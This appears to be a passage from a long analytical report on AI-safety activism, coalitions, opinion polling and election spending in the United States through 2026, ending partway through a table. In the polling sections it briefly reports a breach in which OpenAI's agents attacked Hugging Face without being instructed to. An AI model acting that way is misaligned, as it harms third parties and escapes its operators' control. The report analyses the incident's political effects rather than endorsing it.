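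Social Change Lab found something similar outside the laboratory. It surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group of people whom the protests had not reached, so something else that month could have contributed.

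By contrast, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in 2020 in which people supported a movement less when its members, for example, blocked a highway or vandalised property. The findings are compatible, since a group that blocks a road can lose support while a more moderate group gains some, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

Violence seems to be much more damaging. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

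Stop AI got its most prominent coverage in December 2025, when national news outlets reported that a member had vanished after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. The group says it is committed to nonviolence, but it had so few active members that it could do little to keep people from associating it mainly with this story.

Either effect requires people to have heard of the radicals. Just Stop Oil was famous in Britain, but most Americans have probably never heard of Stop AI. For now, the group's tactics may matter mainly to the staff of the companies it blockades.

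### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

People who disagree about AI dominance can work together if they want to stop the same thing. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote it as a condition on federal money for broadband. Its opponents came from all over American politics:

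| Opponent | Main concern |
|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Keeping their power to protect consumers |
| 17 Republican governors | States' rights |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican | Children's safety, and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices |
| Common Sense Media and bereaved parents | Harm to children from chatbots and social media |
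| Steve Bannon | The power of large technology companies |
| Trade unions | Jobs and the treatment of workers |
| Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | State safety rules for the most capable AI, among other harms |

They did not have to agree on what a good AI law would say, only that states should be free to pass one.

The alliance nearly split at the end. On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. The deal would have given some of the most persuasive opponents much of what they wanted, while still blocking state rules on catastrophic risk. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics warned that companies would use this phrase to challenge almost any law, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

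Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how united senators were. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so only four Republicans had to join them. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

The vote left California free to act, and in September 2025 the state required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. People worried about AI dominance gained from this, though few of the concerns in the table were about AI dominance.

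### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

Coalitions find it easier to agree on what to stop than on what to do. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) put the audience at nearly 300.

The Future of Life Institute organised the event around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition had drafted in several workshops and ratified in New Orleans that January. According to the institute, the declaration contains 33 principles under five themes, the first of which is keeping humans in charge. Its preamble gives many kinds of people a reason to sign, mentioning jobs, childhood, family, faith, national security and the concentration of power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The organisations listed on the declaration's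 website include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as PauseAI and ControlAI.

Sanders came to the issue through his concern about inequality. He said at a November 2025 discussion with Geoffrey Hinton that the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it" (The Georgetown Voice, *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had*, 2025). By the time of the assembly, he was also warning that AI could escape human control, and Representative Greg Casar had joined him on his planned bill to ban superintelligence.

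Bannon fears that a handful of executives will gain national power without answering to anyone. "We're not doomers," he told the audience. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reports that he accused AI companies of using the current alarm to create "a moat, a cartel", so he distrusted the warnings that Sanders found persuasive.

Other speakers and guests came for their own reasons. Some were parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Randi Weingarten leads the American Federation of Teachers, whose members work with children and may worry about their own jobs. Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium out of concern for children and musicians, also spoke, as did Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican Representative Chip Roy.

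The two main speakers wanted very different remedies. Sanders asked for a law and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted President Trump to act without Congress, and he wanted to "quarantine" American AI from China first (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Doing both would be hard because a treaty needs some trust and contact between the two countries, and Bannon wanted to send Chinese researchers home.

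The event was valuable mostly as a signal that Republicans and Democrats could worry about AI without breaking with their own party. It did not change political leaders' positions, at least that week. Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" the day before. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. The House's upcoming vote was on a bill to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres.

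### Religious leaders

Churches can reach people who would never join a march outside Anthropic, and their authority doesn't depend on expertise in AI. After his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with an encyclical on workers' rights. Leo XIV said AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". In 2026 he devoted an encyclical to AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, so it gives bishops and Catholic schools a reason to discuss the subject long after news coverage ends.

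Concerns about dignity and work can lead to concern about AI dominance, but they are separate. A Catholic may object to a machine that replaces a nurse or a confessor even if people remain in charge of it. The Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, mentions "existential risk", but in a passage about autonomous weapons.

Some American evangelicals raised concerns closer to the worry about superintelligence. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore, the president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a network of Hispanic churches, wrote to Trump about machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They also said they did not want to slow AI down. Moore's organisation later signed the Pro-Human Declaration. Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, spoke at the assembly in Washington.

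### Campaigns against data centres

Local campaigns have attracted people much more easily. On a weeknight in September 2025, hundreds came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. That was about as many people as had joined the largest AI safety marches in London and San Francisco. The township has around 8,000 residents, and the meeting usually attracted about three people. More than 100 people spoke against the plan, and they went on until after two in the morning.

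Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI considers fears about water use exaggerated, since factories and farms use far more, but accepts that data centres need a lot of electricity and can raise other customers' bills. For people worried about AI dominance, a campaign against data centres is useful if it makes computing power scarcer. But a company that loses one site may build in another county, and residents may lose interest in AI once the project has moved. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the local fights to national policy with a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

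Humans First tried to build a national movement on the same anger. The Center for AI Safety lent it start-up money, and the centre's staff were its first employees. It began as a bipartisan group, but in spring 2026 it decided to recruit only conservatives, with the Republican activist Amy Kremer as its chair. Its progressive staff were to form a separate organisation. The Dossier, which is hostile to the group, called this proof that Humans First had never been a real grassroots movement.

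Humans First's protests against data centres on 18 July did not go well. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), another hostile account, cites Fox News footage of five thinly attended events and says that a Green Party chapter organised one near Chicago. Both outlets wanted to embarrass Humans First, but the episode suggests a difficulty for national groups. The residents of Howell already had a reason to come, but a national group had to give people one, which let opponents ask who was funding the effort.

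### A broad alliance or a narrow one?

The best argument for a broad alliance is that the people worried about superintelligence are too few to win on their own. The London march, for example, drew 300 people. The defeat of the moratorium also protected state safety laws that Encode could not have saved alone. And people who join over other issues may come to worry about AI dominance once they are involved. PauseAI UK describes the fear of losing a job as a "stepping stone" to confronting extinction, which fits the message tests that found jobs and children more motivating.

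People who prefer a narrow alliance reply that partners get to decide what counts as victory. An actors' union can win its members control over the use of their voices without slowing the development of superintelligence at all, and it then has less reason to continue. PauseAI UK put its main demand in its name because it expects constant temptation to weaken that demand.

People who march together can judge the event very differently. PauseAI UK called its February march with Pull the Plug "a great success of coalition building". Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended because he fears extinction, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and described a mood of general left-wing hostility to technology companies. Allies have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee,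 while Sanders endorsed her challenger.

A lawsuit from November 2026 gives some support to the case for broad coalitions. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reported that four non-profits had sued five companies to freeze frontier AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They ask the court to treat the development of self-improving AI and superintelligence as unlawful business practices. So groups that began with other concerns will sometimes adopt the central demand. No court had ruled on the complaint when it was reported, and a decision by a few directors and lawyers doesn't show that the groups' supporters care about superintelligence.

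PauseAI could run a better test in 40 towns with similar data-centre disputes, divided at random into two groups. In 20 towns, its volunteers would help residents fight the data centre and also explain their own worries about superintelligence. In the other 20, they would spend the same amount of money on talks about superintelligence alone. A year after the disputes ended, researchers would count how many people in each town had contacted a legislator about a ban on superintelligence that did nothing for water, bills or jobs. The first group should have more of these people if the broad approach works. If most residents stopped campaigning once they had won their dispute, the second group should have at least as many.

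The Blackburn deal nearly tested the organisations in the same way. It offered groups concerned about children and artists a separate settlement, but it collapsed, partly because the exemptions looked too weak to trust. Nobody knows how many of those groups would have kept fighting if the exemptions had been strong.

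## Did campaigns or events raise public concern?

If campaigns or events have changed how people see AI, polls that repeat the same question should show it, but few pollsters repeat their questions. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, says that comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. A new question asked during an alarming week may find a high level of concern, but there are no earlier results to show whether concern has risen.

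YouGov and Pew Research Center have each repeated the same questions to Americans for several years. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". This question comes closer to AI dominance than most poll questions, though it leaves out a future in which people survive but hold no power. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be negative. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports whether people are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, which measures concern about AI in general.

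| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Expect negative effects on society (YouGov) | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | 37% |
| December 2022 | | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | | |
| Summer 2023 | | | 52% |
| November 2023 | 43% | | |
| Summer 2024 | | | 51% |
| December 2024 | 36% | 34% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% | 50% |
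| Spring 2026 | | 46% | |
| June 2026 | | | 52% |

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

The largest jump in the table is Pew's 14-point rise between December 2022 and summer 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the first poll, so most people had not yet tried it. By the second poll, millions had used it and could also have heard about the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Pew did not ask in between, so its polls don't show how much of the rise came from ChatGPT itself and how much from the warnings.

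YouGov's American series can't either, because it began on 3 April 2023, after ChatGPT and the pause letter. Its British polling on threats to human survival had been running for six years when *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a 10-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat. That series has a baseline from before ChatGPT, but YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and the extinction statement as background to the rise.

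The warnings continued after 2023, yet Americans became less worried about extinction. YouGov's figure fell from 46% to 43% in November 2023, in a survey of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023), and to 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs. The total drop is too large to be chance. Some of it might come from a change in the survey, since the April 2023 poll had only three questions and the later one asked about many sides of AI. But the drop also fits Downs's account of how the public loses interest in an unsolved problem.

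Concern then recovered from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI kills everyone, came out in April. Six points is about 16 million American adults, but the scenario's website had almost a million visitors worldwide in its first weeks, so most of those adults can't have read it. They could have heard about it from someone else. Some of the rise may also be noise, since each poll had a margin of error of about four points.

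Even the general trend in those years is unclear. The share of YouGov respondents who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose steeply in early 2025, then stayed level. It was 46% in the survey that YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April. Gallup (2026), using different questions, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and became less favorable only in 2026, most of all among young adults.

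### The breach and the warnings of September 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, looked like the focusing event advocates had been waiting for, because AI systems had harmed a real company without anyone telling them to. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development.

Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after all of this. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), published on 30 September, the figure was 53%. The November exit poll, in which two-thirds expected more harm than good, is not comparable because its question was about society and only voters were surveyed.

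Reuters and the polling company Ipsos did find a small increase in concern. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a three-point change in a poll of 1,277 people could easily be chance.

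General concern about AI was already high before the breach. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI reached the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear, conducted that spring. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh. Someone who already expected this much harm could have become afraid in July of losing control of AI and still have given Quinnipiac the same answer.

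The breach seems to have affected insiders first. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, but most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. By 20 September, 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Many people probably learned of the breach that month, when someone cited it as an example in a warning.

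### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

The biggest recent change is among liberals. Between 2023 and June 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Because the parties were moving in opposite directions, Pew found them almost equally concerned in 2025. A year later, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

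Concern about extinction followed the same pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their increase alone would raise the national figure by roughly five points. Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

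The breach can't explain Pew's result, because Pew finished its survey in June. A campaign about extinction also seems unlikely to alarm liberals but not conservatives. More likely, people were taking cues from their parties. President Trump had sided with the AI companies, and Democrats who distrust him may have come to distrust them too. For advocates who want support from both parties, this is more worrying than the 2025 figures suggested.

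### How much depends on the wording

The two most quoted polls that autumn had no earlier results to compare with, so they show how people felt at the time but not whether their views had changed.

The first poll, conducted by the research firm Public First for Politico, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, the three days after Amodei's essay. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% thought the risk was very low, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know.

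The first three groups add up to the 63% in the headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all of them as fearful, but the largest of the three groups had only called the risk moderate. One person may use "moderate" to mean a 5% chance and another 40%, and either may think the risk is worth taking for new medicines.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and published the results in October. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The definition is fair, but reading that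 AI would be better than people at strategy and persuasion may make it easier for voters to imagine losing control. The word "companies" may also have increased opposition, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The table compares these results with other American polls from 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar were proposing (reported by Common Dreams). The Argument, an online magazine, asked registered voters about extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

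| Pollster | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Data for Progress, September | Support pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% |
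| Bryson Gillette, September | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
| Politico, September | Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |

Someone could find a figure in these polls to support almost any account of public opinion. More people supported a permanent ban on superintelligence than thought a slowdown would be good, though the ban is far more drastic. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 47% chose slowing down, which left fewer to choose stopping. Politico also offered the argument that AI should continue because of its benefits, and 31% chose that. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults had supported an immediate pause until AI was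 proven safe. Politico's 48% therefore does not show that support for a pause fell during a year of alarming news.

Answers to YouGov's question about the end of the human race are hard to interpret. A person who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably answer "very concerned", because everyone would die, or "not very concerned", because it probably won't happen. Naming AI may also prompt some of the worry. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, close to the usual figure for AI alone, even though that wording also covers nuclear weapons. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

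### Did advocates or events change minds?

Timing can rule out some causes. The breach did not make liberal Democrats more concerned before June 2026, and Coxon's resignation can hardly explain the support for Sanders and Casar's bill, because Data for Progress published its poll the next day. But timing can't show which event mattered when a product, a letter and a famous resignation all come within a few months.

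The case that advocates changed minds directly is fairly weak. Concern about extinction fell in 2024 while they were still campaigning, and in the message tests, hearing one argument seemed to persuade few people. Advocates may have had more effect in 2023, when their warnings were new and came from people as eminent as Hinton.

Events are a more likely cause of that year's rise in concern. ChatGPT reached far more people than any open letter, and Pew asked about AI in daily life, where people had encountered ChatGPT themselves. Hugo de Garis predicted roughly this effect from household robots. Yet using AI does not seem to make people fear it. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, which is much more optimistic than the public overall. Chapman also found that heavy users worried less. On the other hand, 49%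 of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction in late 2024, compared with 36% of everyone. People may need to know more about AI than how to use a chatbot before they worry about it taking power.

A third explanation is that advocates and events both contributed. Advocates had argued for years that AI systems might pursue aims nobody gave them. Someone who knew that argument could see the Hugging Face breach as a first example rather than one more hacking story. In Engagious's focus groups, warnings about the future sounded less like fearmongering after people heard about the breach, which fits this explanation.

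This explanation is probably the best of the three for 2026, but it's also the hardest to refute. Advocates can credit their earlier warnings if concern rises after an event, or say they hadn't warned people enough if it doesn't. A researcher could test it by showing news of the breach to two random groups, only one of which had first read the argument about unintended aims. YouGov could also repeat its 2025 question to panel members who answered it then. If people who had never heard a warning became just as worried after the breach as those who had, the warnings had little effect.

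### What other countries could add

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France as in the United States, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause.

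So American party politics can't be the main reason people take the idea seriously, though it may explain why Americans disagree about it more than Europeans and Canadians do. Americans were also more likely to think humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. 17% of them thought so, while the average across all six countries was 12%, so the other five averaged about 11%. Coxon, Amodei and most of the politicians arguing with them are American, so Americans probably heard more of the September warnings, but they may already have been gloomier in August, before the warnings.

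Only earlier poll results could settle that. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that worry was also growing in Britain during the September warnings. To learn what caused the increase, a pollster would need to ask the same question in several countries before and after an event, then see whether worry rose most where the warnings got the most news coverage. If worry rose just as much in countries where the breach made news but hardly anyone had heard of Coxon or Amodei, the breach would be the better explanation.

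### Many people expect extinction and vote on something else

Belief in the danger and salience are easiest to separate in The Argument's poll, which questioned 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the breach. Jain reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter did the first but not the second. The rest follows by subtraction. Out of every 1,000 voters:

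| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| Do not | 40 | 690 | 730 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 who expected extinction, 20 (about 7%) put AI among their top two issues, compared with 40 of the other 730 (about 5.5%). Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a political priority. These figures are imprecise because of rounding, and the 20 could be anything from about 10 to 30, but even 30 would be only one in nine. Most of the voters who put AI first or second must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

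People may leave extinction off the list because they think it is far away or that no politician can prevent it. Some probably said "likely" without giving it much thought. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares this with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to change opinion.

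The breach and the September warnings apparently did not make AI a top concern, since David Shor ranked it 22nd of 39 issues that autumn. But a candidate for Congress in southern Virginia wrote in The New Republic that voters asked about AI at every event in the first week of his campaign, in December 2025, although he had planned not to mention it for the first few months. They mostly asked about their children, scams against elderly parents and which skills were still worth teaching. By the following summer, a 73-year-old watermelon grower was asking him about "rogue bots" that might "just kill us all". The candidate had studied AI policy at Stanford and admits to steering conversations towards AI for years, so he may have remembered these questions better than others. Still, voters raising a subject themselves is better evidence of salience than their answers to a pollster's question about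 it.

### Is it a moral panic?

A columnist for Townhall (2026) called alarm about AI a moral panic encouraged by the industry's own leaders and compared it to the Salem witch trials. As evidence, he cited a "sea change in less than a year". He wrote that in December 2025 Americans were split about evenly between supporting data centres, opposing them and having no view, and that by September 2026, 63% thought AI could destroy humanity.

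These polls asked about different things. A person can fear extinction but welcome a data centre, or the reverse. Talking Points Memo described the two concerns as separate channels of opposition. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were already concerned about extinction, so the public did not suddenly go from indifference to concern.

Politico's poll is better evidence for the charge. It came days after a burst of frightening statements, and 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a view that few AI researchers hold. The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five signs of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the people held responsible, wide agreement, a reaction out of proportion to the danger, and volatility. The polls show plenty of concern, distrust of company leaders, and majorities in both parties who see at least a moderate risk. There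 is less evidence of volatility, since Quinnipiac's result barely changed between March and September.

The two sides disagree about whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger, and no poll can settle that. Calling the fear a panic assumes that the danger is small, which the columnist needed to show. Advocates likewise can't use a poll to show that the danger is large, because 63% of the public could be wrong. Talking Points Memo, which is much less friendly to the AI industry, also warned against treating majority opinion as a guide to the real risk.

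The public's demands on AI are fairly moderate for a panic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. The Virginia candidate compared this to buying a lawnmower, which people can assume won't blow up because regulation and liability laws give the manufacturer a reason to make it safe. Even the Townhall columnist accepted that some rules were necessary, though he thought a complete halt to innovation would be suicidal.

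## What happened when the issue reached elections and legislatures?

In 2026 Americans could vote for candidates who promised stricter AI rules, as well as tell pollsters they wanted them. Groups with opposing views on AI spent more than $100 million to influence who won. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

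### Two ways to use election money

A group can support candidates who share its views on AI by running advertisements on whatever issues matter in the district, such as prices or the border. Or it can run advertisements about AI and ask voters to judge candidates by their record on it. The first approach can get friendly candidates into Congress without any voter having thought about AI. The second is meant to make voters care more about AI, which is risky for a group whose position is unpopular.

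Leading the Future mostly took the first approach. Technology executives and investors launched it in August 2025 to press for light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. They modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry uses to reward its friends in both parties and punish its opponents. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main super PAC with one arm for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission) and a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. The biggest known donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

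Public First, which Brad Carson leads with the Republican Chris Stewart, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. So the AI industry funded much of the campaign for regulation as well as the campaign against it.

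Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that both networks' television and online advertisements largely left AI out. By contrast, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Shaunna Thomas founded to counter the industry's groups, attacked Republicans and Democrats in four states over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran advertisements in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania about Republicans' record on AI.

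Guardrails Alliance also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, whose campaign came close to making AI dominance an issue. He called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. But he also tied AI to jobs and affordability, and he attacked his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, for benefiting from Elon Musk's money. People could vote for El-Sayed because of jobs, affordability or Musk's money without caring about the ban, so his race was a poor test of support for it.

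Reports of how much the groups raised and spent differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

| Group | Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
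|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Raised in the second half of 2025, by its own account | HR NEWS |
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Promised by donors, as announced early in the campaign | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $27.4 million | Spent on primaries | UA.News |
| Leading the Future | About $10 million | Spent on the general election | Stan |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spent on the midterms overall | NDTV Profit |
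| Public First | $80 million | Raised by the summer or autumn of 2026 | Scripps News |
| Public First | Over $63 million | Spent on the midterms overall, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
| Both networks | $50.7 million | Spent on primaries, according to federal filings | HR NEWS |
| All AI super PACs | $79 million | Spent on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Some of the money Leading the Future announced may have been pledges. Its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly in 2025, and the network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Its spending on primaries and the general election adds up to about $37 million, not $54 million. The rest may have gone to staff, issue advertisements and state races, including more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. A tracker of House and Senate races would miss that spending,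 which probably also explains much of the gap between $79 million and the two networks' combined total of $117 million.

These were large sums for a single issue, but not for the election as a whole. Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Alex Bores's defeat

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that two "AI safety champions", California state senator Scott Wiener and New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, announced runs for the House in the same week of autumn 2025. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models.

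Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat.

Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's best-known success, but a strange one, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The attacks may have helped Bores for a while. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, though, and Public First's $15 million also made Bores better known. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and lost, so the race is weak evidence that money decides such contests.

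Leading the Future may have cared more about its effect on other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thought it wanted to intimidate politicians into not "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. A state senator considering a similar law would have noticed the $8 million whether or not it changed any votes in Manhattan. Election results can't show how many bills legislators decided not to introduce because of the spending.

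Some of the attack's funders also pulled back. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not donate again. The same month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises.

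### The November results

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th District, both with help from Public First. Each had written a well-known state AI law, but only Wiener's was mainly about catastrophes. Rutinel's mostly addressed discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026. Rutinel made his work on AI central to his campaign, so his victory shows that a candidate can do this and win, but not that his voters feared AI dominance.

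The industry's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham (NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

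Guardrails Alliance had better luck with its targets. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, Republican Aaron Flint in Montana and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez in California, and that both lost. A terrible year for Republicans could explain Flint's loss, but not the defeat of Gomez, a Democratic incumbent. Gomez may have had other weaknesses, though, and one race in Los Angeles is too little evidence for general conclusions about political advertising.

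On election night, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who had won easily, told supporters that technology magnates were building bunkers even as they warned that their AI risked human extinction. Three years earlier, people in the White House briefing room had laughed when a reporter asked about that risk.

### 41 of 48 against 10 of 17

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress. When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of them (85%) had won and two races were still undecided. The share would rise to 90% if its candidates won both. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten (59%) won.

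A higher rate need not mean more influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing people who would win anyway. Suppose that candidates in safe seats always win, and that a group's money raises the chances of a candidate in a close seat from 40% to 50%. Group A supports mostly safe candidates and Group B supports only candidates in close races. The numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
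|---|---|---|
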